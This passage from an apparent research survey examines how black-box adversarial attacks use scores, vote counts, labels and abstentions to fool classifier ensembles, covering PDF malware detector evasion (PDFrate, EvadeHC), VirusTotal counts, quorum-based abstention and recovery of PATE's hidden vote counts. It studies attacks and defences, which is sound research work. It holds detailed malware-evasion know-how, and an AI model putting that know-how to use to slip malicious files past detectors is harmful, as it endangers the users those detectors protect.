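An attacker who sees only the top class's probability can't start from the original image, because the target class isn't the top class there and its probability is hidden. The attacker instead starts from a real image of the target class, then alternates between moving it closer to the original, as long as the target stays the top class, and raising the target's probability.

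With labels alone, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing probability with a proxy. They added random noise of up to 0.001 per pixel value to the image, queried 50 noisy copies and used the results to estimate how firmly the image held the target label. When the system returns one label, this amounts to the share of copies that get the target label:

$$\hat{S}(x') = \frac{\text{noisy copies labelled as the target}}{50}.$$

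If 40 noisy copies get the target label before a change to the image and 45 get it after, the change has moved the image deeper into the target's region, even though the image itself gets the same label both times. The attacker has in effect taken a vote among the copies, much as region-based classification does. If such a defence published its vote count, an attacker could get a similar proxy score from a single query.

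The proxy uses many queries because each direction estimate needs 50 scores and each score needs 50 queries, or 2,500 in total. This explains most of the gap between the last two rows of the table. The label-only attack used 54 times as many queries as the attack with the top probability, and each of its scores took 50 times as many. The 2.7 million queries reflect one way of replacing a score, so another label-only attack might need fewer.

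The differences still affected the price of an attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image classifier that cost at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack would have cost about $22 with all the probabilities, $113 with only the top one and $6,500 with labels alone.

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a list of labels of varying length with "confidence scores" that appeared to be neither probabilities nor logits. With a looser limit of 0.1 on the change to each pixel value, the attack produced an image that still looked like skiers but was labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. A number can guide an attack without being a calibrated probability, which suggests that a vote count could also do so if it changes often enough.

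The attacks in the first two rows of the table differ in their starting images as well as their feedback, and the starting point can matter a great deal. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) used the attacker's own models to find better starting points for score-based attacks. On ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this cut the average number of queries by more than 75% without changing the feedback from the target.

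Label-only attacks also need far fewer queries than they did in 2018, as GuidedRay and the attack by Wang and colleagues show, though neither faced exactly the same task. The factor of 234 between the first and last rows is therefore a poor estimate of how much scores help an attacker now.

Scores still seem to help against stronger models. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, ran targeted attacks under the L-infinity norm on defended ImageNet models, including two with adversarial training. Among the label-only attacks, Opt attack and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, and three others succeeded on about 40%. Score-based attacks varied widely and used from a few thousand to 40,000 queries. The best of them, MCG, lost only 10% to 15% of its success rate compared with an undefended network. These attacks use different search methods, so the comparison doesn't separate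 the value of the score from the quality of the search.

None of these targets was a voting ensemble, and a vote share may be much coarser than a probability. If Ilyas and colleagues' formula used the vote share of three networks, probes of 0.001 would almost always leave the count unchanged. The formula uses random vectors in opposite pairs, so equal counts would cancel and the estimate would be zero. An attacker would have to use larger probes.

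### PDFrate: a vote that anyone could see

PDFrate is a random forest that detects malicious PDF files. Anyone could submit a file through its public website and get back a score. Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, explain that the forest has 1,000 trees and that the score is the share of them that vote "malicious". The usual threshold is 0.5, so the verdict was a majority vote and the public score gave the vote count.

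When 1,000 trees vote, the count changes in small steps, well before the verdict changes. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) applied 1,000 different sequences of five random changes to one malicious file and recorded how far each sequence moved PDFrate's score. They then repeated the test on a file that had already been changed. The spread of score changes was similar both times, so an attacker could expect to keep finding changes that switch more trees' votes to benign.

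Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, used the score to guide an automatic search. The program made random variants of a malicious file, ran them in an isolated test machine to check that they were still malicious, and kept the ones with the lowest scores for the next round. It found variants that passed as benign for all 500 files in the test. In one case, the score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, so more than half of the trees changed their votes.

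The search took less than six days on one desktop computer, or about 16 minutes per file. Xu and colleagues ran it against an open-source copy of PDFrate because they didn't want to flood the public website with automatically generated malware. The copy used 135 of PDFrate's 202 features and performed almost as well. It returned the same kind of vote share, so the result shows what an attacker could do with a public count, but not how many more queries the attacker would have needed without one.

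Xu and colleagues thought hiding the score would make the search much harder and "may make our approach infeasible". They also warned that it might not stop an attacker who could build a similar detector. Smutz and Stavrou tested such attacks on the live site, using 100 files made with an offline copy. With the usual threshold of 0.5 and without the "uncertain" answer they propose for close votes, 72 files passed as benign when the attacker knew only which features PDFrate used, and 95 passed when the attacker also knew the training data and the type of classifier. The attackers chose their changes using the offline copy, so they didn't need the public count to guide the search.

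### The same detector with accept-or-reject answers

A year after Xu and colleagues' study, Dang and colleagues showed that hiding the score did not prevent evasion. Their program, EvadeHC, received only "accept" or "reject" from the detector. They tested it on the same 500 files and the same open-source copy of PDFrate, and it found an accepted variant of every file. Most files took no more than 494 queries, and the hardest took up to 786.

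EvadeHC built its own score from the detector's yes-or-no answers. It applied a sequence of random changes to a file and counted how many it took before the detector accepted the file, and how many before the file stopped being malicious. The attacker could measure the second number without querying the detector. A file scored better if it was closer to being accepted while still malicious. For one file tested against another detector, acceptance took 60 changes on average, but the file stopped being malicious after 42, so EvadeHC had to find variants that the detector would accept before they stopped being malicious.

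Like Opt attack, EvadeHC turns labels into distances, but it saves queries by using a single binary search to find the best five of 20 sequences. A simpler label-only search that tested one file per random sequence needed about 1,500 queries for most files.

Dang and colleagues then compared EvadeHC with their own run of Xu and colleagues' score-guided search. They made the detectors stricter by lowering the threshold for calling a file malicious, and allowed each attack 2,500 queries per file. They also included Hidost, which scores a file by its distance from a single boundary instead of by votes. Its usual threshold is 0. The table shows the share of the 500 files for which each attack succeeded.

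| Detector and threshold | Guided by the score | EvadeHC, labels only | Simpler search, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 26% | 35% | 5% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 50% | 62% | 8% |

EvadeHC had less information but did better on the two strictest detectors. This means that EvadeHC was the better search, not that the score hurts an attacker, since anyone who sees the score can ignore it and run EvadeHC. Dang and colleagues give two explanations. First, EvadeHC also measured how close each file was to losing its malicious function, while the score-guided search checked only whether it had. Second, a detector's score is an unreliable guide if an attacker can fool the detector. Dang and colleagues also turned off a feature of Xu and colleagues' program that reused successful changes from one file on the next.

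The vote margin still predicted how hard a file would be to attack. The files that took EvadeHC the most queries had higher original scores than the rest, and Xu and colleagues found that most files with scores below 0.95 needed only short sequences of changes. An attacker who sees the count can therefore start with the files that have the closest votes. Suya and colleagues measured the benefit of choosing inputs in a different setting, attacks on single ImageNet networks that return full scores. When an attacker needed only 10 successes from 100 images, a carefully chosen order took over 70% fewer queries than a random one.

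### What a clean comparison would require

None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of the count. That would require attacking the same ensemble twice with the same inputs, starting points and query budget, and changing only whether the answer includes the count. Dang and colleagues come closest for a voting system, since they ran both attacks on the same forest and the same files, but the search methods differed. Ilyas and colleagues kept the network fixed and used closely related attacks for the top probability and the label, so their comparison isolates the effect of a score fairly well, but only for one network and an early label-only method.

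The test would also have to let the attack use the count properly. RayS, for example, keeps a sign flip only if the label is still wrong at a smaller perturbation size. A version with access to the count could start inside the correctly labelled region and keep any flip that reduces the correct label's vote count. Running both versions on ensembles of 3, 25 and several hundred voters would show whether the gain grows with the number of steps, as the staircase argument implies.

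### VirusTotal's public count

VirusTotal publishes another kind of vote count, the number of antivirus engines that flag a file. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Samples against Ensemble Learning-based Windows PE Malware* (To, Le and colleagues, 2023) reports that an average of 58 out of 73 engines flagged each of 2,000 unaltered malicious Windows programs. A count over 73 engines carries at most 6.21 bits. The paper's attack used only whether an altered file had evaded the target detector, so the experiment doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by using the count.

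VirusTotal also lists each engine's finding, which can provide up to 73 bits. If two separate changes each remove one detection, the count doesn't show whether they evaded the same engine or two different ones, but the list does. Combining the changes is more likely to help if they evaded different engines.

How useful the count is to an attacker also depends on the security team's threshold. If the team treats a file as malicious when a majority of the 73 engines flag it, an attacker starting from 58 detections has to remove 22 of them. Smutz and Stavrou used a much stricter rule, labeling a test file malicious if three or more engines flagged it. Under that rule, the attacker has to remove 56 detections. If the engines stop flagging the file one at a time, the team's verdict stays the same through the first 55 changes, while the public count falls with each one.

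## Does abstaining on a close vote protect the system or inform the attacker?

A system can keep its vote count private and still refuse to answer when the vote is close. To do this it needs a quorum $q$, the smallest number of votes a label must get before the system returns it:

$$F_q(x) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } N_c(x) \ge q, \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if no class has } q \text{ votes.} \end{cases}$$

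The quorum must be more than half the voters, so that two labels can't both reach it.

### Five voters and a quorum of four

Suppose five voters all label a photograph "cat", and an attacker makes them switch to "dog" one at a time.

| Voters switched | Vote (cat–dog) | Majority vote | Quorum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–0 | Cat | Cat |
| 1 | 4–1 | Cat | Cat |
| 2 | 3–2 | Cat | Abstains |
| 3 | 2–3 | Dog | Abstains |
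| 4 | 1–4 | Dog | Dog |
| 5 | 0–5 | Dog | Dog |

The quorum makes deception harder, because the attacker has to fool four voters instead of three to get "dog". It also makes denial of service easier, because fooling two voters stops the system from answering. In general, if all $n$ voters start out right, an attacker must switch $q$ votes to get a wrong label and $n-q+1$ votes to force an abstention. Raising the quorum by one vote therefore makes deception one voter harder and denial of service one voter easier. If the system requires unanimity, fooling a single voter makes it abstain.

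The quorum changes distances in the same way. Let $r_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th smallest of the voters' own distances. No wrong label lies closer than $r_{(4)}$ and no abstention closer than $r_{(2)}$, whereas under a majority vote no wrong label lies closer than $r_{(3)}$. Suppose the five boundaries are flat and equally far away, and the shortest paths to any two of them form an angle with a cosine of 0.3, which is within the range that Devvrit and colleagues measured. The nearest wrong label is then 6% farther away than under a majority vote, and the nearest abstention is 9% closer than the majority's boundary. If the boundaries are at right angles, the wrong label is 15% farther and the abstention 18% closer.

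Ordinary inputs also trigger abstentions. If five voters are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote between two classes is wrong on 0.86% of inputs. Requiring four matching votes cuts this to 0.05%, but the system then abstains on 8.1% of inputs. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that ordinary performance trades off against robustness however the designer chooses which inputs to refuse.

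### What an abstention gives away

With two classes, a system that can abstain has three possible answers, which carry at most 1.58 bits. A plain label carries at most 1 bit, and a five-voter count at most 2.58. An attacker who knows that the system needs four of five votes to return a label can infer from an abstention that the vote was three to two, but not which label was ahead.

Abstaining on close votes gives the system two boundaries, where a majority vote has one. The inner boundary separates the right label from abstention, and the outer one separates abstention from the wrong label. The majority changes at a point between them that the attacker can't see. But the inner boundary is closer to the original input than that point is, so an attacker who starts from the original input gets a sign of progress sooner.

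Abstentions can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. In the earlier example, the attacker adds random noise to a photograph to find out whether a change has raised each voter's error rate from 10% to 12%. With five independent voters, this took about 390 queries per version with the vote count and 2,700 with only the label. If the system abstains unless a quorum of four voters agrees, the attacker can measure how often it fails to answer "cat". That rate rises from 8.1% to 11.2%, and about 730 queries are enough to detect the change. With 25 voters and a quorum of 20, the attacker needs about 280 queries, compared with 80 with the vote count.

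An attacker could therefore use the abstention zone as a staging point:

1. Run an ordinary hard-label attack that counts an abstention as a success. This finds a small change that fools two of the five voters.
2. Continue from there, enlarging or adjusting the change until the system returns a wrong label.

The second step may be difficult. Inside the abstention zone, the answer stays the same when the third voter switches, so the attacker is again searching without feedback. The two voters easiest to fool may also not belong to any group of four that a single input can fool. The three-voter example is an extreme case because no input fools both A and C. If that system requires unanimity, fooling any one voter makes it abstain, but it never returns a wrong label.

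An attacker who wants an accepted wrong label can also ignore the hint by treating an abstention like a correct answer and counting only a wrong label as a success. The attacker still needs a starting image that gets a wrong label. Random noise may not work, because four voters would have to agree on a label for it, but a clear photograph of a dog usually will.

From that starting point, HopSkipJump follows the outer boundary just as it would follow a majority's. The quorum moves the boundary by changing which voter is pivotal. With two classes and a quorum of four, the pivotal voter switches when three of the other voters are already wrong and one is still right.

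### An "uncertain" answer for malicious PDFs

Smutz and Stavrou, in *When a Tree Falls* (2016), tested abstention on PDFrate, the forest of 1,000 trees that detects malicious PDF files. They call their method mutual agreement analysis. If $v$ is the share of trees that vote "malicious", the agreement is

$$A = 2\,\lvert v - 0.5 \rvert .$$

$A$ is the vote margin divided by the number of voters. In most tests, the detector answered "uncertain" when $A$ was below 50%, meaning that between 25% and 75% of the trees voted "malicious". A verdict therefore needed about 750 of the 1,000 votes.

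They tried this on the disguised files from their tests of the live site. A program called Mimicus had disguised these malicious files by adding harmless-looking features. Each row of the table covers 100 files.

| What the attacker knew | Called benign by majority vote | Called benign with the uncertain band | Called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 72 | 2 | 96 |
| Features and training data | 74 | 10 | 90 |
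| Features and type of classifier | 85 | 7 | 93 |
| All three | 95 | 33 | 67 |

With the band, the detector abstained on most of the files that had fooled the majority, including 62 of the 95 made with full knowledge. It no longer called these files benign, but someone still had to find out what they were.

The detector abstained on few harmless files. Smutz and Stavrou ran PDFrate on 100,000 PDFs from a real network's web and email traffic, 273 of them malicious. A version trained on a public collection of files labeled 1.6% of the harmless PDFs uncertain. A version trained on a larger, private collection labeled only 0.46% of them uncertain, or 455 files, and correctly flagged all 273 malicious ones. Those 455 files still outnumbered the malicious ones, and each would need a slower test or a human analyst.

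They also varied the width of the band. The next table gives results for the privately trained version on files from an attacker who knew the features and classifier type.

| Votes for "malicious" that count as uncertain | Disguised files called benign | Harmless files called uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No band | 84% | 0% |
| 40–60% | 31% | 0.15% |
| 25–75% | 7% | 0.46% |
| 10–90% | 0% | 1.27% |
| Anything short of unanimity | 0% | 46.4% |

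For this detector and this attack, a wide abstention band was worthwhile, and only a unanimity requirement was impractical. How often the system abstains on ordinary inputs depends on how often the voters agree on them. When Smutz and Stavrou rebuilt Drebin, an Android malware detector, as a random forest, the 25–75% band covered about 4.5% of harmless apps.

### When the voters agree on the wrong answer

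Abstaining on close votes can't catch an attack that fools nearly all the voters. One group of files hid a complete malicious PDF inside a harmless one, in a compressed section that PDFrate didn't unpack. The publicly trained version confidently classified 93 of 100 such files as benign, and the privately trained version 81. Every tree used features extracted by the same program, so no tree had evidence of the hidden PDF.

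Smutz and Stavrou also tested how voters must differ for their disagreement to be useful. They built ensembles of 100 support vector machines and tested them on two sets of 100 attack files designed to fool a single such machine. When each voter trained on a random part of the training files but used every feature, the ensemble called all the attack files benign, so having many voters didn't help when they all relied on the same features. When each voter trained on all the files but used only a random tenth of the features, the ensemble flagged 99 files in one set and 92 in the other as uncertain or malicious. When each voter used an eighth of the features instead, the ensemble flagged only five and one.

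No attacker in the study adapted to the uncertain band. Other researchers had written Mimicus before Smutz and Stavrou published their method. Mimicus tried several disguises offline and kept the one with the best score, but it didn't keep searching for a score below 25%. No one used repeated "uncertain" answers from the live system to guide a search.

The closest test of an adapted attack is by Dang and colleagues, who ran EvadeHC against stricter thresholds. It still succeeded on about a third of the files when a file had to get below 35% of the votes to pass. Getting below 25% should be harder, so the band would probably stop more files at the same budget, though not necessarily all. An "uncertain" answer would also have shown the attacker when a file had got below 75%, long before the detector accepted it.

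Smutz and Stavrou recommend hiding exact scores because attackers can use them to see which changes help. Their "uncertain" answer gives attackers a coarser version of the same information.

### Looking at which leaves the trees use

A detector can also abstain when an input reaches an unusual combination of leaves, one in each tree, even if the vote is not close. Devos, Perini and colleagues use this signal in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2023). Most possible combinations never occur in the training data. In one of their examples, eight small trees have 385,214 possible combinations, but the dataset has only about 20,600 entries. An attack that alters a few features just enough to change several trees' outputs is likely to produce a combination that no ordinary input has produced.

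Their method compares the input's leaves with those of correctly classified training examples that have the same predicted label. It finds the closest example and counts the trees in which the two reach different leaves:

$$\text{score}(x) = \min_{x'} \#\{\, i : \text{leaf}_i(x) \ne \text{leaf}_i(x') \,\}.$$

If this score is above a chosen threshold, the system abstains. Calculating the score took less than 0.2 milliseconds per input for most of the eight datasets tested.

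Devos and colleagues compared this score with $1 - \lvert 2p - 1 \rvert$, which measures how close the ensemble's output is to an even split. Here $p$ is the ensemble's probability for one of the classes, so the measure is one minus Smutz and Stavrou's agreement, with a probability in place of the vote share. The table gives the chance that each measure rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

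| Ensemble | Attack ends near an even split: leaves | Closeness | Attack ends far from an even split: leaves | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Forest trained for robustness | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The closeness of the vote was a very good signal of attacks that stopped as soon as the label changed, but a much weaker signal of attacks that made the ensemble confident in the wrong label. This is a serious problem for a quorum, because an attacker who knows about the quorum will continue until enough voters agree. The leaf score still caught most of the attacks that produced confident wrong labels.

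However, all four attacks in the experiment ignored the detector. None searched for misclassified inputs that reach a familiar combination of leaves, and none worked from labels alone. Abstaining based on leaves reveals less about the vote margin, but it still gives the attacker a third answer with its own boundary, and an attacker could try to stay on the accepted side.

### Does an "unknown" class stop boundary attacks?

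Chen and colleagues, who created HopSkipJump, suggested that abstention might hinder all hard-label attacks. These attacks need queries near the decision boundary, so they may work poorly if a system widens the boundary by adding an "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs. Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

In *Besting the Black-Box* (2021), Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump and RayS against systems that can abstain. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with L-infinity limits of 0.05 and 0.1. They allowed RayS 10,000 queries per image. An attack succeeded only if the system returned a wrong label, so an abstention counted as a failed attack.

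The simplest system was a single network that abstained when its highest probability was below 70%. Its robust accuracy was 0%, the same as that of a network that never abstained. Abstaining did not stop these attacks because the attacker only had to move the image a little further, to where the network was confident in the wrong label.

Mahmood and colleagues then tested ensembles of two, four or eight networks that answered only when all of them agreed. Each network first applied its own secret transformation to the image, such as enlarging it and shifting some pixel values, so that the networks would fail on different inputs. They considered the transformations essential because two networks of different designs gave no real security without them.

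The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the two hard-label attacks was 87%. It came from a version that picked six of its eight networks at random for each query and required those six to agree. On Fashion-MNIST, a version that picked two of eight reached 92%, but a single adversarially trained network, which always gave an answer, reached 96%.

The random choice makes it hard to credit these results to abstention. Mahmood and colleagues explain that the same image can get different answers on different queries, which spoils the attack's estimate of direction. An attacker facing a fixed set of voters would not have this problem. They also didn't try an attack built for unreliable answers, such as PopSkipJump.

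The ensembles also lost a lot of accuracy on ordinary images. On Fashion-MNIST, requiring all eight networks to agree reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 77.8%. The study measures robust accuracy only on images that the system labels correctly before the attack. Against attacks that used a substitute network trained on the system's answers, the eight-network version had a robust accuracy of 89.9%, which is only about 70% of all the test images, and that 70% includes some abstentions.

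Counting abstentions as successes for the defence makes sense if the only danger is a wrong label, but it hides denial of service. A system that refused every altered image would score 100%. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which studies attacks that extract private information from a model, avoids this problem in its attack experiments by making the model always return a label, so that an attack can't fail "simply because the model refuses to answer".

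*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) models abstention as a game in which the classifier's owner first sets the rule for abstaining, and an attacker then decides whether it is worth changing what the classifier sees. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how many queries a hard-label attack would need.

The scoring can hide a lot, as a test from November 2026 shows. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* evaluates eight ensembles of two to six ballot classifiers, again requiring full agreement. All eight scored 100% against images made by ADBA, the label-only attack, at perturbation limits of 8/255 and 16/255. Unlike the image ensembles, the system also kept perfect accuracy on ordinary ballots.

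But the researchers appear to have made the altered images by attacking single classifiers, without searching for images that would fool the whole ensemble. For one pair of classifiers at the lower limit, none of the images made against either one fooled the other, so the pair was almost certain to score 100%.

By the same figures, ADBA fooled the first classifier on half of the altered ballots, and the second classifier read all of those correctly, so the pair would have disagreed and abstained on half. The attack would not have made the pair misread any ballot, but an attacker who wanted ballots set aside for inspection would have succeeded half the time.

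## Can a hidden vote count be recovered from labels alone?

An attacker can sometimes work out a hidden vote count by sending the same input many times, but only if the answers vary. A deterministic ensemble returns the same label every time, so repeating the query adds no information. If chance affects the result, a close vote produces a mixture of labels, while a lopsided vote nearly always produces the same one. The attacker can then infer the margin from how often each label appears.

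### When the answer never changes

A deterministic ensemble returns the same label each time it receives the same input, so an attacker has to change the input to learn more, for example by adding noise and averaging the labels. This shows how the ensemble treats nearby inputs, not how its members voted on the original. The distance to the decision boundary doesn't reveal the count either. Five identical voters always vote five to zero, even on an input very close to the boundary, while an input with a three-to-two vote can be far from the boundary if the three majority voters are hard to fool.

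An owner can also make a randomized classifier deterministic, so that the same input always gets the same label. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a method that fixes the random draws in advance, runs the classifier once with each draw and takes a majority vote. With enough draws, the deterministic version is provably almost as robust as the randomized one. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations the attacker can choose from.

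### When chance affects the answer

How much the label frequencies reveal about the vote count depends on where the randomness enters. If a system answers each query with the label of one voter picked at random, a three-to-two vote for "cat" gives "cat" 60% of the time, so the frequencies match the vote shares.

One ensemble that Mahmood and colleagues tested picks six of its eight networks at random and answers only if those six agree. If each network always gives the same label to the same image, the system answers every time when all eight agree, 25% of the time when seven do and 3.6% of the time when six do. An attacker could usually tell these cases apart by submitting the image a few dozen times, and so could use the random choice that disrupted the attack in their experiment to learn how many networks agreed.

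### PATE: adding noise to protect the training data

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-studied randomized vote, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), for sensitive data such as medical records. The data's owner divides the records into separate sets and trains one voter, called a teacher, on each. For each query, PATE counts the teachers' votes, adds a separate random number to each class's count and returns only the class with the highest noisy total.

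Noise is added because the result of a plain vote can depend on a single teacher. If two classes are tied, one changed vote decides the result, and that vote may have changed because of one person's record. With noise, a changed vote is never certain to change the result. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes separate training sets with a noisy vote as the dominant way to make predictions private.

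The first version of PATE drew its noise from a Laplace distribution. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) switched to a Gaussian, which produces extreme values less often and so changes the winner less often when the margin is large. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) tested a wider family of noise distributions and found that the Gaussian was close to the best at returning the true winner.

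PATE's guarantee is a form of differential privacy. Take two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. For every set of outcomes $S$, the system $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The privacy loss $\varepsilon$ grows with each answer, and PATE stops answering once it reaches a set limit. At $\varepsilon = 1.97$, one record can make an outcome at most about seven times as likely, apart from $\delta$, a small allowance for failure.

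### Working back from 81% to a margin of 50

With two classes, recovering the margin takes one line of algebra. Suppose 250 teachers vote 150 to 100, and PATE adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 to each count. The difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of $40\sqrt{2}$, or about 56.6. The leader wins unless this difference wipes out its 50-vote lead:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.884) \approx 0.81 .$$

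Here $m$ is the margin, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The leader gets 81% of the answers. An attacker who observes a share $\hat{p}$ turns the formula around:

$$\hat{m} = \sigma\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\hat{p}) .$$

The standard error of this estimate is about eight votes after 100 queries and 0.8 votes after 10,000, at which point the attacker knows the margin to within about one vote. An attacker who knows that there are 250 teachers can also recover the two counts, 150 and 100. An attacker who doesn't know the noise level learns only the ratio of the margin to the noise, but PATE's designers treat the noise level as public.

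### Recovering ten counts at once

Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, extended this idea to any number of classes. If $N_k$ is the true count for class $k$, its noisy total follows a normal distribution centred on $N_k$. Class $k$ wins if its total takes some value $a$ and every other total is lower. Adding up over all possible values of $a$ gives the probability that PATE returns $k$:

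$$Q_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi_k(a) \prod_{i \ne k} \Phi_i(a) \, da .$$

$\phi_k(a)$ is the density of class $k$'s total at $a$, and $\Phi_i(a)$ is the probability that class $i$'s total is below $a$.

The attack has three steps:

1. Send the same input many times and record how often each label comes back.
2. Start from a guess at the counts, calculate the frequencies it predicts with the formula, and adjust the guess by gradient descent until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones.
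3. Add the same number to every count so that they sum to the number of teachers. This step is necessary because the frequencies depend only on the differences between counts.

The second step takes hours of computation per input, but it needs no further queries.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on real vote counts that the 2018 PATE team had published. The votes came from 250 teachers labelling MNIST digits and SVHN photographs of house numbers, each with ten classes. Wang and colleagues drew 15 vote counts from each dataset, five each with high, medium and low agreement among the teachers, and simulated PATE's noisy answers with a noise level of 40. They stopped the queries at the privacy budgets from the 2018 paper, 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN.

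The average error, meaning the share of votes that the attacker assigns to the wrong class, was 0.11 on MNIST and 0.05 on SVHN, or about 27 and 12 votes out of 250.

Part of this accuracy comes from how lopsided the votes were. An attacker who sees one label, assumed to be the true winner, and assigns all 250 votes to it would have an average error of 0.28 on the same MNIST counts and 0.11 on the SVHN counts. The attack's error was less than half of that. All five high-agreement SVHN votes were unanimous. For these, the attacker would almost never see a second label, and the rule that no count can be negative probably accounts for much of the accuracy.

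The budgets come from a version of PATE that abstains when the winner's count, after extra noise, falls below a threshold. The formula used in the attack omits this step. The abstention rate would give the attacker another frequency, which depends on the leader's count itself instead of on differences between counts. With the MNIST settings, a threshold of 200 and extra noise of 150, the ensemble would answer 37% of the time when the leader has 150 votes. An attacker could estimate that count to within about two votes from ten thousand queries, if the budget allowed that many.

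### Why more noise made recovery easier

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack with a fixed limit of 10,000 queries and noise levels of 40, 60, 80 and 100. The error tended to fall as the noise rose and was often as low as 0.03. This is surprising because noise usually makes an average less accurate.

To estimate the vote counts, the attacker needs to see the losing labels, but without noise every answer is the winning label. In one MNIST vote, the winning class got 214 votes and no other class got more than eight. At a noise level of 40, the formula predicts that only about nine answers in 10,000 will be for the other nine classes combined, which is far too few to estimate nine counts. At a noise level of 100, it predicts about 3,000 in 10,000.

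Too much noise also hides the count, because all the labels become about equally common. Wang and colleagues tried extreme noise levels on one SVHN vote and found that the error was highest with almost no noise, fell at moderate levels and had started to rise again at a noise level of 400. The two-class formula gives the same pattern. The table shows the predicted standard error of the margin after 10,000 queries, for a vote of 150 to 100.

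| Noise level | Leader's share of answers | Standard error of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.98% | 2.6 votes |
| 20 | 96.1% | 0.7 |
| 40 | 81.2% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 63.8% | 1.8 |
| 400 | 53.5% | 7.1 |

The best noise level for the attacker is a little under half the margin. At a margin of 50, raising the noise from 40 to 100 makes the estimate worse. But at a margin of 200, which is more typical of the votes in the experiment, the same increase cuts the standard error from about 10 votes to 2.6. More noise therefore helps the attacker when the teachers mostly agree, but not in every case.

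### Why the attack does not break differential privacy

The attack doesn't reveal whether any one record was in the training data, which is what PATE guarantees to hide. One record affects one teacher, so in a two-class vote it changes the margin by at most two votes. The privacy budget keeps the attacker's estimate too rough to detect a difference that small, but the attacker can still easily detect a margin of 50.

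The size of this gap follows from the accounting rule in the 2018 paper. Ignoring any savings from agreement among the teachers, the cost of $T$ queries is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{T\lambda}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda - 1}$$

for any $\lambda$ above 1, and the owner can choose the value that gives the lowest cost. With the MNIST settings ($\sigma = 40$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$), a budget of 1.97 allows about 120 queries. In the two-class example, the standard error is then about seven votes. The 10,000 queries that gave an error of one vote would far exceed the budget.

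With more noise, each query uses less of the budget, so the attacker can send more queries. Under this rule, more noise always helps an attacker who uses the whole budget, but the standard error never falls below about 6.4 votes. A refined rule deducts less from the budget for queries on which the teachers agree, so the attacker can send more of those.

The privacy budget an attack uses is therefore a poor guide to how well the count is hidden. Wang's thesis on the same attack, *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2024), reports a correlation of −0.20 between the privacy budget an attack used and its error, so attacks that used more were at most slightly more accurate. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) measured leakage of information about the training data, which differential privacy does limit, and did not try to recover vote counts. It tested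 PATE and three related systems and found much less leakage when the attacker could not choose the queries.

### What the recovered counts revealed

Wang and colleagues wanted to recover the vote counts because the counts can expose private facts about the person whose data the attacker submits. They trained 250 random forests on census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, after removing the education columns. They expected the forests to disagree more about people with PhDs, who make up about 1% of the records, because each forest was trained on few of them. Their attacker guessed that a person had a PhD if fewer than 75% of the forests agreed.

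In a test group with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75% of these guesses were right, or three for every false one. In the full population, where only 1% of people have PhDs, there would be about three correct guesses for every 99 false ones, so a guess would be right about 3% of the time.

The attacker can make the guess without an exact count. With two classes and a noise level of 40, if 75% of 250 forests agree on a label, that label makes up 98.6% of the noisy answers. The attacker therefore only has to judge whether the second label appears more than 1.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran the whole attack from labels alone on 20 people, within a budget of 1.9, and got results similar to those from the true counts, but 20 people are too few to measure the accuracy precisely.

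### What randomness costs a boundary attack

An attacker looking for an adversarial example has a different problem, because random answers disrupt the search for the decision boundary. PopSkipJump, the version of HopSkipJump that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built for random answers, assumes that the chance of the correct label changes along the search line in an S-shaped curve. Its binary search estimates where the curve crosses one half, how steep it is, and how often answers are wrong even far from the crossing. These three values determine how many random probes the direction estimate needs. If $C$ is the cosine between the estimated and true directions, then in an image with $d$ values the number of probes is about

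$$n \approx \frac{C^2}{1 - C^2} \cdot \frac{d - 1}{\alpha^2} ,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how strongly each answer depends on the direction of its probe. PopSkipJump calculates the $C$ that HopSkipJump would achieve with reliable answers, then solves for the $n$ that gives the same $C$ with random ones. For an MNIST image, 100 reliable answers give a cosine of only about 0.27. If 10% of the answers are wrong, $\alpha$ falls by a fifth, which gives the 1.56-fold increase in probes described earlier.

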